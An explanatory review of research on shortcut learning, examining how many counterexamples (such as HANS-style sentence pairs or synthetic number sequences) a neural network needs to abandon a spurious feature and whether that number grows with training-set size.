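# How many counterexamples stop a neural network from adopting a shortcut, and does the number grow with the training set?

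## What are shortcuts and counterexamples, and how is the number needed measured?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to rely on a feature of the input that predicts the right answer in most training examples but does not determine it. Such a network scores well on test data from the same source as its training data, but fails on data where the feature no longer predicts the right answer. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* (2020), an essay by Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen, Robert Geirhos and Claudio Michaelis, describes a network trained to tell stars from moons on images where every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions rather than the shapes. Shape would have worked equally well on the training images, so the difference only showed on images with the positions changed.

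Position is the shortcut here, and shape is the intended feature, which actually determines the label. A star in a moon's corner would be a counterexample, which is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. With enough counterexamples, position stops being a good way to lower the training error. The open question is how many are enough, and whether that number grows with the training set.

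### The word-overlap heuristic

Much of the work on this question in language processing goes back to one case in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). A standard training set for this task, MNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs, with hypotheses that crowdworkers wrote. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "yes, it follows" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. That rule is often right, but it is wrong for the premise "the doctor saw the lawyer" and the hypothesis "the lawyer saw the doctor".

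To check, they built a test set called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 pairs per template. It covers word overlap and two narrower versions of the same heuristic, and the heuristic gives the wrong answer in half of the pairs. BERT, a pretrained language model that was then state of the art, got 84% on MNLI's test set. On the word-overlap part of HANS, it got 95% when the premise implied the hypothesis and 16% when it did not, where guessing would give 50%. It got 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object.

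The training data make this unsurprising. Among the MNLI training pairs with full word overlap, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 with the label "entailment" (the premise implies the hypothesis) and 261 without it. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) rounds this split to 90% and 10%. Even the 261 overstate the evidence against the heuristic, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right by learning a second simple rule about negation while keeping the heuristic.

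McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new HANS-style pairs to the training set, about 8% of its original size, half of them counterexamples. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on every part of HANS. This shows that counterexamples can work, but the paper doesn't establish how many of the 15,000 BERT needed. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) add in *When does data augmentation help generalization in NLP?* that the experiment both increased the number of overlapping pairs and reduced the proportion of them labelled "entailment" to a half. Either change could have caused the improvement.

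Classifiers still exploit shortcuts of this sort. *UNMASK* (2026) tested ten candidate shortcuts in MNLI classifiers and found that nine were exploited by at least one of its two model architectures. The negative result for the tenth rests on only 27 sentence pairs.

### Four kinds of example

The shortcut and the intended feature can each be present or absent, which gives four kinds of example. For word overlap they look like this (the pairs for "both" and "shortcut only" come from McCoy and colleagues; the other two are illustrations in the same vocabulary):

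| Kind | Do the words overlap? | Does the premise imply the hypothesis? | Premise / hypothesis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Yes | Yes | The judge was paid by the actor. / The actor paid the judge. |
| Neither | No | No | The judge was paid by the actor. / The doctor danced. |
| Shortcut only | Yes | No | The actor was paid by the judge. / The actor paid the judge. |
| Intended only | No | Yes | The judge was paid by the actor. / Somebody gave the judge money. |

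"Both" and "neither" pairs are agreeing examples, because a model that looks only at overlap gets them right. Shortcut-only and intended-only pairs are counterexamples. Shortcut-only pairs are much easier to produce. Jha and colleagues point out that templates can generate them in bulk, while a good intended-only pair, which is implied without shared words, probably needs a human writer.

Papers use different names for shortcuts, intended features and counterexamples. Jha and colleagues call shortcuts weak features and intended features strong features, so their counterexamples are weak-only or strong-only. Lovering and colleagues write s for the spurious feature and t for the target feature, so their counterexamples are s-only or t-only. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses surface and linguistic features, and calls counterexamples of both kinds inoculating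 or disambiguating data. *Complexity Matters* (2024) uses spurious and core features. Other papers call counterexamples minority groups or bias-conflicting examples.

### The counterexample budget

Let N be the number of training examples and k the number of counterexamples among them. The counterexample budget is the smallest k that brings a model's error on held-out counterexamples below a stated level.

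Lovering and colleagues measured a closely related quantity. They started with 2,000 artificial English sentences, replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of them with shortcut-only examples, and recorded the lowest percentage at which the model's F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) on the test set exceeded 0.99. These steps are coarse, so if 0.1% fails and 1% succeeds, the number needed could be anywhere from 3 to 20 sentences.

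A budget means little without its error level, and an experiment by Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, shows why. They took sentences from MNLI and swapped subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added the original and the swapped sentence to MNLI as a non-implied pair, trained BERT on the result, and tested it on HANS:

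| Swapped pairs added | Accuracy on subject/object swaps | Accuracy on non-implied passives | Accuracy on implied pairs with overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19% | 1% | 96% |
| 101 | 53% | 4% | 93% |
| 405 | 100% | 29% | 77% |
| 1,215 | 100% | 13% | 77% |

BERT needs 101 pairs to exceed 50% accuracy on subject/object swaps, and somewhere between 102 and 405 to reach 99%. For passives ("The senators were helped by the managers" does not imply "The senators helped the managers"), even 1,215 pairs do not get it to 50%, and the fall in accuracy from 29% to 13% gives little reason to think that more pairs of the same kind would. Min and colleagues suspect that pretraining left BERT with a poor representation of passives, so that it would have to learn the construction more or less from scratch. All of these results are for one model, one shortcut and one training set.

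The kind of counterexample matters too. Min and colleagues found that accuracy on all the non-implied overlap pairs in HANS was 28% with no added pairs, 31% after adding 1,215 pairs built by turning sentences into the passive, and 73% after adding 1,215 swapped pairs. Even on passive sentences, accuracy was higher with the swapped pairs (13%) than with the passive ones (1%).

The number needed also depends on which kind of example is used for testing. In an artificial task with short sequences of numbers, Jha and colleagues found that shortcut-only counterexamples lowered the error on shortcut-only test examples but barely changed the error on intended-only ones, except when the intended feature was as easy to detect as the shortcut. So there may be a number of counterexamples that is enough for one test but none that is enough for the other, because the model can stop relying on the shortcut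 without learning to recognise the intended feature when it occurs alone. Shortcut-only errors matter to someone who wants a classifier not to infer a label from a person's gender, while intended-only errors presumably matter to someone who wants a model to learn what sentences mean.

In the last column of the table above, accuracy on implied pairs with overlap dropped from 96% to 77% as accuracy on the counterexamples went up. In a more extreme case, McCoy and colleagues left implied passives out of the added data but kept the non-implied ones, and BERT then got 0% on implied passives, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no". If the number needed is defined only by accuracy on counterexamples, a model can therefore meet the definition by replacing one shortcut with another. A careful measurement also checks accuracy on examples that agree with the shortcut.

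### A fixed number or a fixed share

At a single training-set size, a number and a share are the same fact in different units: 2,000 counterexamples in a set of 200,000 are 1%. Only experiments at several sizes can tell which of the two the model responds to. A simple way to write the possibilities down is

budget = c × Nᵃ

where c depends on the model, the error level and the pair of features (including how easily the model can extract each of them). The exponent a is what the dispute is about. If a = 0, the budget is the same number at every size; call this the count rule. If a = 1, the budget is a constant fraction of the training set; call this the share rule. The claim by Jha and colleagues that the number needed is in many cases independent of the amount of training data is the count rule.

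Suppose a model needs 100 counterexamples when N is 10,000, or 1% of the data. If N rises to 1,000,000, the model still needs 100 under the count rule, or 0.01% of the data, but 10,000 under the share rule. If a is 0.5, it needs 1,000. Somebody writing counterexamples by hand could therefore have 100 times as much work under the share rule as under the count rule.

The exponent a need not lie between 0 and 1, or stay constant as N grows. It could be negative if larger training sets help the model find the intended feature. It is also hard to measure precisely. Given budgets at two training set sizes, a is the logarithm of the ratio of the budgets divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the sizes. If the experimenter tries values of k in tenfold steps, each budget is uncertain by up to a factor of ten. Over a hundredfold range of N, that can move the estimate of a by up to 0.5 in either direction,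 so a true exponent of 0.5 could be estimated as 0 or 1 and mistaken for either rule.

### What "a larger training set" can mean

There are at least four ways to give a model more training, and they are different experiments.

One way to reduce the number of counterexamples needed is to use more pretraining data, the unlabelled text that a language model is trained on before it is trained on the task. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the published model, which had been pretrained on about 30 billion. They then trained each model on 20 classification tasks in which a surface feature (does "the" come before "a"?) and a linguistic one (is the main verb in the "ing" form?) fitted the labels equally well, and replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the examples with counterexamples.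 In general, models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples, and the published model needed few or none. Models with little pretraining could often detect the linguistic feature when it was the only one that fitted the labels, but still tended to use the surface feature when both did. These results are evidence about c but not about a, because the size of the labelled training set did not vary.

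A training set can also grow by taking a larger sample from the same source, in which case the number of counterexamples k and the total number of examples N grow together. If MNLI were ten times its size, it would contain roughly 2,600 counterexamples to word overlap instead of 261, and they would still be about 0.07% of the data. If 2,000 counterexamples are enough at any dataset size, the larger dataset would remove the shortcut without anyone writing extra pairs. But if counterexamples must make up 1% of the data, enlarging the dataset this way would never remove it.

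The cleanest test of the two rules is to hold k fixed and add only agreeing examples, so that the counterexamples' share of the training set falls. The choice of agreeing examples still matters. The 261 counterexamples in MNLI are 0.07% of all the pairs but 11% of the pairs with full word overlap. Adding a million pairs without overlap would lower the first percentage but not the second, and it is not obvious which of the two a model responds to. Jha and colleagues avoid this problem by building their sets half from "both" and half from "neither" examples, so that the two percentages fall together.

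Finally, training on a larger set usually takes more updates. Suppose the set contains 100 counterexamples and the model trains for three epochs (full passes through the data) in batches of 32 examples. At N = 10,000, training takes about 940 updates, and a counterexample appears on average in every third one. At N = 1,000,000, it takes about 94,000 updates, and a counterexample appears about once every 310, but each is still used three times. If the experimenter instead stops at 940 updates in both cases, only about three counterexamples appear in total during training on the larger set, which very likely weakens their effect. Min and colleagues trained for three epochs whatever data they added, whereas Jha and colleagues trained until the error stopped improving, so their number of updates could vary between runs. The number of counterexamples that is enough under one stopping rule may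 not be enough under the other.

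## Where does the claim that the number is independent of training-set size come from?

The count rule comes from a small project at Brown University by Rohan Jha, Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick. Jha put an early form of it in a short abstract on his website. A weaker form appears in the first version of their paper, posted on 30 April 2020, but does not appear in the second version, posted on 9 October 2020. Only the April version includes an experiment that varies training-set size over a wide range.

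### About 20 counterexamples

Jha, whom Pavlick advised at Brown, was studying when deep models learn simple heuristics instead of general rules. His abstract has no date, but it ends with a plan to vary the difficulty of the features. The April paper does that, so the abstract probably came first.

Jha reported that models trained on synthetic data learned the general rule after about 20 counterexamples, whether those 20 were 50% of the relevant examples or 1%. "Relevant" presumably means examples that contain the shortcut. If so, there were 40 such examples in one case and 2,000 in the other. Under the share rule, a model that needed 20 counterexamples among 40 should have needed 1,000 among 2,000. Jha's result is therefore evidence against the share rule, but weak evidence, because he gave no details of the model, features, error level or number of runs.

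Jha added that the number 20 also seemed to hold for BERT on MNLI, where performance rose sharply after he added 20 counterexamples for each of 30 templates. That makes 600 sentence pairs, or about 0.15% of MNLI. The HANS test set also has 30 templates, and the word-overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer for only half of them. If Jha used the same templates, only 300 of the pairs were counterexamples. Either way, the two numbers match only because the synthetic task's 20 is a total and BERT's 20 is per template. If he had spread the same 600 pairs over 60 templates, the number per template would have been 10. He also didn't vary the size of MNLI, so the BERT result can't show whether the model needs a fixed number of counterexamples or a fixed share of the training set.

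### The size test of April 2020

For the April paper, Jha and colleagues trained a small network to label sequences of five numbers as 1 or 0, with a vocabulary of 50,000 numbers. The network had an embedding layer, which turns each number into a vector, a one-layer LSTM, which reads the sequence one number at a time, and a small classifier on top. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2. They paired it with five intended features in turn:

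| Intended feature | Meaning | Example (with the shortcut) | Difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains 1 | 1 occurs somewhere | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.50 |
| Prefix duplicate | The first two numbers are equal | 2 2 11 12 4 | 0.52 |
| First-last duplicate | The first number equals the last | 2 4 11 12 2 | 0.55 |
| Adjacent duplicate | Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 11 12 2 2 4 | 1.43 |
| Contains first | The first number occurs again later | 2 11 2 12 4 | 1.54 |

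To get the difficulty scores, they trained the network to detect each feature directly, on 200,000 examples, and added up its validation error over the epochs. A higher score means the network took longer to learn the feature. The shortcut is exactly as easy to learn as "contains 1". They also kept the duplicates in the test sequences out of the training sequences, so that the network had to learn a pattern and not particular numbers. For example, if a test sequence had 3 3 as its duplicate, no training sequence contained 3 3.

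The first experiment started with 200,000 agreeing examples and added between 10 and 100,000 counterexamples, half of them shortcut-only and half intended-only. For "contains 1", ten counterexamples brought the test error close to zero. For the two hardest features, ten made almost no difference, and the error did not reach zero until 100,000 examples, a third of the training data, were counterexamples. The number of counterexamples needed for near-zero error therefore varied by a factor of about 10,000 depending on the intended feature, with the size of the initial set unchanged, so 20 is not a general constant even within one artificial task.

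They then repeated the experiment with initial training sets of between 100,000 and 10 million examples, leaving out "contains 1", which the network learned at once at every size. For most features, with the number of counterexamples fixed, a larger training set made no substantial difference to the error on either kind of counterexample. They had expected a larger training set to dilute the counterexamples. In their example, 5,000 counterexamples are 5% of a training set of 100,000 but 0.05% of one of 10 million. The result for most features is why their abstract says that the number needed is "in many cases" independent of the amount of training data.

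There were exceptions, all of which point towards dilution. With 10 million initial examples, fewer than 50,000 counterexamples seemed to work less well than the same number in smaller sets. The results for the two harder features, adjacent duplicate and contains first, also looked more like dilution than those for the two easier ones.

These results are much stronger evidence against the share rule (a = 1) than for a = 0. The training sets span a factor of 100, so under the share rule a feature that needed 1,000 counterexamples at the smallest size would have needed 100,000 at the largest. That would be hard to miss in a plot, so the share rule is probably wrong for the easier features in this task. But if a were 0.25, the number needed would grow only about threefold. Jha and colleagues did not average the size experiments over all five of their random seeds, because the large runs took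 too much compute, so a threefold change could easily be mistaken for noise.

The answer may also depend on how much error is acceptable. With 200,000 initial examples, the error for most features came near zero only when counterexamples made up at least 20% of the training data, which means at least 50,000 of them. Adding that many puts the training set outside the range where Jha and colleagues saw dilution. Fewer might be enough for a moderate error with 200,000 initial examples, but the number needed would probably be higher with 10 million. So a could be close to zero for a strict error level and clearly positive for a lenient one.

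A larger training set can also help the model in this task by giving it more examples from which to learn a useful vector for each number. Each of the 50,000 numbers appears ten times on average in 100,000 sequences, and a thousand times in 10 million. This might make the intended feature easier to learn and offset the dilution. If so, the curves are flat because two opposite effects cancel, and there's no reason to expect them to cancel in other tasks. Jha and colleagues tried smaller vocabularies. They got similar results with 5,000 numbers, but with 500 the network could not learn the intended features at all. They report no runs that vary vocabulary and training-set size together.

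Adding counterexamples made the network worse on agreeing examples only in the runs with 10 million training examples. In those runs, for first-last duplicate and contains first, the error on agreeing examples rose and then fell as the number of counterexamples grew. The clearest case of dilution is also at 10 million, so something else may have gone wrong with training at that size.

Some obvious objections do not seem to matter much. Training stopped when the test error stopped improving, which could make counterexamples look more effective than they would be without such a test set. Jha and colleagues reran some of the experiments with validation error instead and saw no difference. They also checked that extra agreeing examples did not lower the error by themselves, and that counterexamples worked about as well when they replaced agreeing examples as when they were added to them. That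 last check is a weak test of the share rule, because 100,000 counterexamples are 33% of the data when added to 200,000 examples and 50% when they replace half of them.

It is unclear how far any of this carries over to larger models. Jha and colleagues say they don't claim the results would hold for more complex models and tasks, such as multilayer transformers trained on language.

### Shortcut-only and intended-only examples

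The size experiment used equal numbers of the two kinds of counterexample. This matters because the two kinds had different effects in a separate experiment with 200,000 initial examples.

Shortcut-only examples weakened the shortcut but barely taught the network the intended feature, except when that feature was "contains 1". Intended-only examples did teach the network to recognise the feature. If the feature was easy, they also stopped the network from relying on the 2. If the feature was hard, the network could still rely on the 2 as well, so it answered 1 for many sequences that contained a 2 but lacked the intended feature.

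Jha and colleagues found this last result interesting because the shortcut had become redundant: the network could have got every training example right without it. But it could also get every training example right with it, as one can see by writing down four rules for answering 1 and checking where each gives the correct label:

| Answer 1 if the sequence has ... | Agreeing examples | Shortcut-only examples | Intended-only examples |
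| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the shortcut | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| the shortcut and the intended feature | Right | Right | Wrong |
| the shortcut or the intended feature | Right | Wrong | Right |
| the intended feature | Right | Right | Right |

If every counterexample has the shortcut but not the intended feature, the "and" rule makes no training errors, however many counterexamples there are. If every counterexample has the intended feature but not the shortcut, the same is true of the "or" rule. Only a mixture of the two kinds rules out both. When the features are easy, the network tends to learn the rule that uses the intended feature alone anyway, but when they are hard, the training data must rule out the other two.

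The April size test therefore gives little information about augmentation with only shortcut-only examples, which is what people usually do when they generate sentence pairs from templates. A flat curve for an even mixture doesn't rule out the possibility that, at any training-set size, no number of shortcut-only examples is enough to produce low error on intended-only ones.

Intended-only examples are also harder to make when there are several shortcuts. Jha and colleagues tested up to three shortcuts, with each intended-only example guaranteed to lack only one of them and free to contain the others. The network learned that no single shortcut was enough for a 1, but its error on intended-only test examples fell more slowly when there were more shortcuts. When the intended-only examples contained no shortcuts, having three shortcuts was no worse than having one. The first case is probably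 more realistic, because removing every shortcut from a real sentence often makes it unnatural.

Other changes made a smaller difference. Randomly flipping some training labels slightly raised the number of counterexamples needed. When any one of several patterns could make the label 1, the network needed more counterexamples for a group of hard patterns than for a group of easy ones. In two of the three groups that Jha and colleagues tried, it could need more for the group than for any single pattern in it.

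### The revision of October 2020

The revised paper, *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (Jha, Lovering and Pavlick, 2020), has a new title, abstract and main experiment, and no longer includes the claim about training-set size. Jha and colleagues now say they can't separate the effect of the number of counterexamples from the effect of their proportion, because they fixed the training-set size at 200,000.

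The task is still to classify sequences of numbers with an LSTM, with four intended features. They combined ten amounts of shortcut-only examples with ten amounts of intended-only examples, from 0 to 100,000 of each, instead of always adding equal numbers of the two kinds of counterexample. This makes 100 combinations for each feature. They trained 1,191 models in total, or about three for each combination and feature.

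They tested the hypothesis that augmentation makes models unlearn shortcuts without learning the intended feature instead, and found partial support for it. When the training set had no intended-only examples, the network failed to learn to use the intended feature by itself, in line with the April results. When the training set had both kinds of examples, the network could learn to do so, but augmentation was less effective if the intended feature was much harder to extract than the shortcut.

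The main new finding is that augmentation often makes the network worse before it makes it better. When counterexamples made up less than about 1% of the training data, the network tended to exchange one shortcut rule for another, and its error could go up. It began to move towards the intended feature only when there were more counterexamples. BERT made a similar exchange in the experiment by McCoy and colleagues, where it apparently learned that a passive premise means "no". So if a model gets worse after a few hundred counterexamples are added to 200,000 examples, that doesn't show that augmentation doesn't work. And because the error doesn't fall steadily, one can't safely find how many counterexamples are needed by trying a single number and adjusting up or down from there.

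This turning point could be a fixed number of counterexamples (2,000) or a percentage of the training set. If it is a percentage, that might explain both the dilution and the temporary rise in error on agreeing examples in the strange runs from April. Those runs had 50,000 counterexamples in a training set of 10 million, which is only 0.5% of the data, so they would still have been in the phase where augmentation hurts. This is a guess, but if it's right, the budget would behave like a fixed share of the data in very large training sets.

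The revised paper also contains a regression that relates the models' errors to properties of their training sets, and the coefficient for total size is not statistically significant. This might look like the old claim in a new form, but it isn't a test of the count rule. There were 200,000 agreeing examples to start with in every run, so the total only changed when the number of counterexamples did, and it never more than doubled. If k is the number of counterexamples, their share is

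k / (200,000 + k)

and every value of k corresponds to exactly one share: 2,000 is 1%, 50,000 is 20% and 200,000 is 50%. For a given mixture of the two kinds, a network that responds to the number and a network that responds to the share could therefore produce exactly the same results, and no regression could tell them apart. Also, a coefficient that isn't significant may still be far from zero if its estimate is imprecise.

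Jha and colleagues dropped the claim without publishing an experiment that contradicts their April result, and the new abstract gives no reason for the omission. They may have come to distrust the large runs, or the question may simply not have fitted the new design. The April experiment is still evidence, and anyone citing the 2020 paper for the count rule should cite that version, along with its exceptions. Together with Jha's abstract, it supports the view that the number of counterexamples needed is probably not a fixed share of the training set when the intended feature is easy to detect. It gives much less support to a fixed number when the feature is hard to detect, which is when people most need augmentation.

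### Has anyone repeated the size test?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the April experiment. Most later studies of how many counterexamples a model needs have varied the percentage of counterexamples in a training set of fixed size, as Lovering and colleagues did in their 2021 follow-up on extractability.

*Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022), a typical case, varied the proportion of counterexamples from 0 to 100%, using 5,000 training examples for questions whose answer is a passage of the text and 4,000 for multiple-choice questions.

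Beyond a certain point, more counterexamples lowered the scores on examples that the shortcut solves. For shortcuts that are harder to learn, adjusting the proportion of counterexamples did not by itself stop the model from learning them.

A more recent study, *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), also measures counterexamples as a share of the training set, and its results don't fit any simple threshold. It trained small models to tell whether the sum of a sequence is odd or even, with a shortcut that gives the right answer in a share r of the training examples. One-layer models with r at 0.7 or above got between 1% and 20% of the counterexamples right throughout 15,000 epochs of training, although up to 30% of their training examples were counterexamples. Two-layer models did better as r rose and counterexamples became rarer, and reached 77% at r = 0.9.

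Other studies did vary the amount of data, but not in a way that tests the count rule. Warstadt and colleagues varied only the amount of pretraining data. Their models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words generalised robustly from the linguistic feature only when counterexamples made up 1% of the task data. Since the amount of task data stayed the same, that threshold could be either a fixed number of counterexamples or a fixed share.

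*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) comes closer. It trained an image classifier on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, a standard set of labelled photographs, with the same class proportions and number of updates each time. It then measured bias amplification, the degree to which a model exaggerates an association in its training data. Above a certain size, more data meant less amplification. (Amplification was also lower in very small training sets, where the model probably hadn't picked up the bias yet.) If only proportions mattered, amplification should have stayed the same, so this is some evidence that absolute numbers matter too. But every kind of example became more numerous, and the model became more accurate in general, which could explain the result without any special role for counterexamples.

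## Why do some shortcuts need a handful of counterexamples and others tens of thousands?

The small network that Jha and colleagues trained needed ten counterexamples for one intended feature and 100,000 for another, with the same initial training set, so the difference must come from c in the formula budget = c × Nᵃ. The best-supported explanation is that c depends on how easily the model can extract the intended feature compared with the shortcut. If both are equally easy, a few counterexamples are enough to make the model favor the intended feature. If the shortcut is much easier, the model already gets most training examples right before it can detect the intended feature, and a few counterexamples have little effect on what it learns.

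### Measuring extractability in bits

Accuracy alone doesn't measure extractability well. With plenty of training data, a classifier might detect two features equally accurately even if it needed 50 examples to learn one and 50,000 to learn the other. Lovering and colleagues therefore used minimum description length (MDL), which depends on both how accurate the classifier becomes and how much data it needs to reach that accuracy. Elena Voita and Ivan Titov introduced this use of MDL in 2020 to study what language models represent.

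MDL comes from a coding problem. A sender and a receiver have the same list of sentences, but only the sender knows the labels, which say whether each sentence contains some feature. To transmit the labels in as few bits as possible, they divide the list into blocks. They have no trained classifier for the first block, so each label takes one bit. Both then train the same classifier on that block and use its predictions to encode the labels of the second. If the classifier gives probability p to the correct label, that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to 0 when p is close to 1, exactly 1 when p is 0.5, and large when the classifier is confidently wrong. They then retrain on both blocks, encode the third, and so on. The MDL is the total number of bits.

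Here is an example with three blocks and invented probabilities:

| Block | Labels | Easy feature | Hard feature | Hard feature, overconfident classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 bits | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 2 | 100 | 15 bits (p = 0.9) | 100 bits (p = 0.5) | 174 bits |
| 3 | 200 | 3 bits (p = 0.99) | 103 bits (p = 0.7) | 347 bits |
| Total | 400 | 118 bits | 303 bits | 621 bits |

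Lovering and colleagues measure relative extractability as the ratio MDL(shortcut) / MDL(intended feature). A value above 1 means the intended feature is easier to extract than the shortcut. If the easy feature is the shortcut and the hard one is the intended feature, the ratio is 118/303, or about 0.39.

In the last column, the classifier has memorised the first block without learning the feature. It gives a probability of 0.9 to an answer that is right only half the time, so encoding each label takes 1.74 bits on average, compared with 1 bit for guessing. Lovering and colleagues saw this with one feature in their number-sequence task, where they measured an MDL of about 398,000 bits for 200,000 labels, about twice what guessing would give. They attributed this to overfitting on the early blocks, which are small. The first contains 0.1% of the data, and each later block is about as large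 as everything before it. A very high MDL therefore partly reflects how overconfident the classifier was. This probably doesn't change the broad ranking of features, because they saw similar overall trends with a simpler measure based on validation loss.

A second source of error is the choice of examples for the classifier. The direct way to measure the intended feature is to train a classifier to tell intended-only examples from "neither" examples. Natural intended-only sentences are hard to write, so Lovering and colleagues trained it to tell "both" examples from shortcut-only ones instead. They tried both methods on number sequences. The four intended features came out in the same order, but the MDL of the hardest was 607,000 bits with the direct method and 398,000 with the substitute, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the MDL values.

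### Does extractability predict the number needed?

The number-sequence task of Lovering and colleagues is close to the one from 2020. An LSTM reads ten numbers instead of five, and the shortcut is again the presence of the number 2. They started with 200,000 examples and replaced up to half of them with shortcut-only examples. The features differ enormously in MDL:

| Intended feature | MDL of shortcut (thousand bits) | MDL of intended feature (thousand bits) | Ratio |
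| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contains 1 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.26 |
| Prefix duplicate | 0.42 | 176 | 0.002 |
| Adjacent duplicate | 0.37 | 242 | 0.001 |
| First-last duplicate | 0.37 | 398 | 0.001 |

For "contains 1", the network made no errors once 200 examples, or 0.1% of the training set, were counterexamples. That was the lowest nonzero rate tested, so the number needed could be much lower. For first-last duplicate, the network still failed when counterexamples were a large part of the training data.

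Some of that failure probably came from the kind of counterexample rather than the number. A network that answers 1 only when both features are present gets every shortcut-only counterexample right, however many there are. All of the networks learned to recognise the intended feature when the shortcut was also present, but not when the intended feature occurred alone. So a smaller number of intended-only examples might have worked where tens of thousands of shortcut-only ones failed.

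This task also has only one easy feature and three very hard ones, so it can't show whether the ratio predicts results for features of intermediate difficulty. The experiments on English sentences are more informative. The model has to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and each of the 20 datasets pairs a grammatical rule with a shortcut. Seven use agreement between subject and verb. Four use words such as "ever", which need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence ("no girl ever played" is fine, but "a girl ever played" is not). Nine use sentences where a verb's object is missing, as in "I know what you recognized". The shortcuts include sentence length, the presence of particular words, the tense of the verb and whether a noun is singular.

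In one of the agreement datasets, the shortcut is to treat a sentence as grammatical if the noun just before the verb is singular. The shortcut works for "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman", which is grammatical and has the singular noun "lawyer" just before the verb. Changing "wound" to "wounds" makes the sentence ungrammatical but leaves "lawyer" in place, so the changed sentence is a counterexample.

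Each training set started with 2,000 sentences. Lovering and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa, two other pretrained language models (T5 and GPT-2), and an LSTM whose only pretraining was a set of word vectors called GloVe. For each model they ranked the 20 datasets by relative extractability and by the lowest percentage of counterexamples that gave near-perfect performance, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of −1 would mean that a dataset with a higher ratio always needed a lower percentage. They also did this with the MDL of each feature on its own, and with the ratio of a different measure, the area under the validation loss curve:

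| Model | Ratio of MDLs | MDL of shortcut only | MDL of intended feature only | Ratio with the alternative measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 | 0.44 | −0.64 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 | 0.14 | −0.72 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 | 0.48 | −0.81 |
| GloVe LSTM | −0.58 | −0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.08 | −0.56 |

For the four pretrained language models, the correlation with the ratio is moderate to strong on every measure. The models used the intended feature without any counterexamples when it was clearly easier to extract than the shortcut.

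The middle columns show that for RoBERTa and GPT-2, the difficulty of extracting the shortcut predicts the percentage of counterexamples needed almost as well as the ratio does, and for BERT it comes fairly close. So the percentage seems to have varied across these datasets largely because some shortcuts were harder to pick up than others. In the number-sequence experiments, the shortcut was always the same, and all of the variation came from the intended feature. Estimating whether a shortcut will take many counterexamples to remove therefore requires considering how hard both the shortcut and the intended feature are to extract.

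The GloVe result is weak. That model learned only 11 of the 20 intended features when trained on them in isolation, and its correlation disappears with the alternative measure. In a later summary, Lovering and colleagues use a different outcome, the average F-score over all the percentages of counterexamples tried. Its correlation with relative extractability is 0.83 for RoBERTa, 0.79 for BERT, 0.73 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for T5, but only 0.14 for the GloVe model, which needed 50% counterexamples on most of the datasets whatever the ratio was. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other pretrained models, though this may be because Lovering and colleagues added a linear classifier to it instead of training it to produce text, as in its pretraining.

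These correlations can't predict how many counterexamples a shortcut will need, because they compare rankings across 20 datasets and the percentage needed has only seven possible values. Someone who measures a ratio of 0.1 learns that the shortcut will probably take more counterexamples than one with a ratio of 0.5, but not whether it will take 20 or 2,000. Lovering and colleagues also say they haven't shown that extractability causes the difference. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task, such as parsing, to make the intended feature easier to extract, and then checking whether the model needs fewer counterexamples.

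### Why the same percentages at two sizes don't test the share rule

The number sequences came in sets of 200,000 and the English sentences in sets of 2,000, with the same percentages of counterexamples in each. Comparing the two looks a bit like a test of training-set size. If hard features needed, say, 10% counterexamples in both experiments, one might conclude that the percentage matters rather than the number, since 10% is 20,000 number sequences but only 200 English sentences.

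These two results don't show that the number of counterexamples grows in proportion to the training set, because the model and the task changed along with the size. The LSTM started from random weights and had to learn what 50,000 arbitrary numbers meant, while BERT had already been trained on a great deal of English. Suppose the count rule is true, and the LSTM needs 20,000 counterexamples at any training-set size while BERT needs 200. The results would again be 10% for both. A hundredfold difference in c between the two tasks would look the same as an exponent of 1, and c can differ by more than that even between two features in the same task.

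To separate them, one would have to train the same model on the same pair of features with 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 sentences. Repeating this for several pairs with different MDL ratios would be worthwhile, because extractability might affect a as well as c. In the April 2020 experiments, the harder features showed more signs of dilution than the easier ones.

### Pretraining can lower the budget

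If the number of counterexamples needed depends on extractability, then making the intended feature easier to extract should reduce that number. Pretraining may have this effect. Warstadt and colleagues found that models with more pretraining generally needed fewer counterexamples.

They scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the correct labels on test sentences where the linguistic and surface features disagreed. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always followed the surface feature. The test sentences came from different templates than the training sentences, so a model couldn't get a high score by memorising sentence patterns. Unlike Lovering and colleagues, they included both shortcut-only and intended-only counterexamples, which rules out the "both features present" rule.

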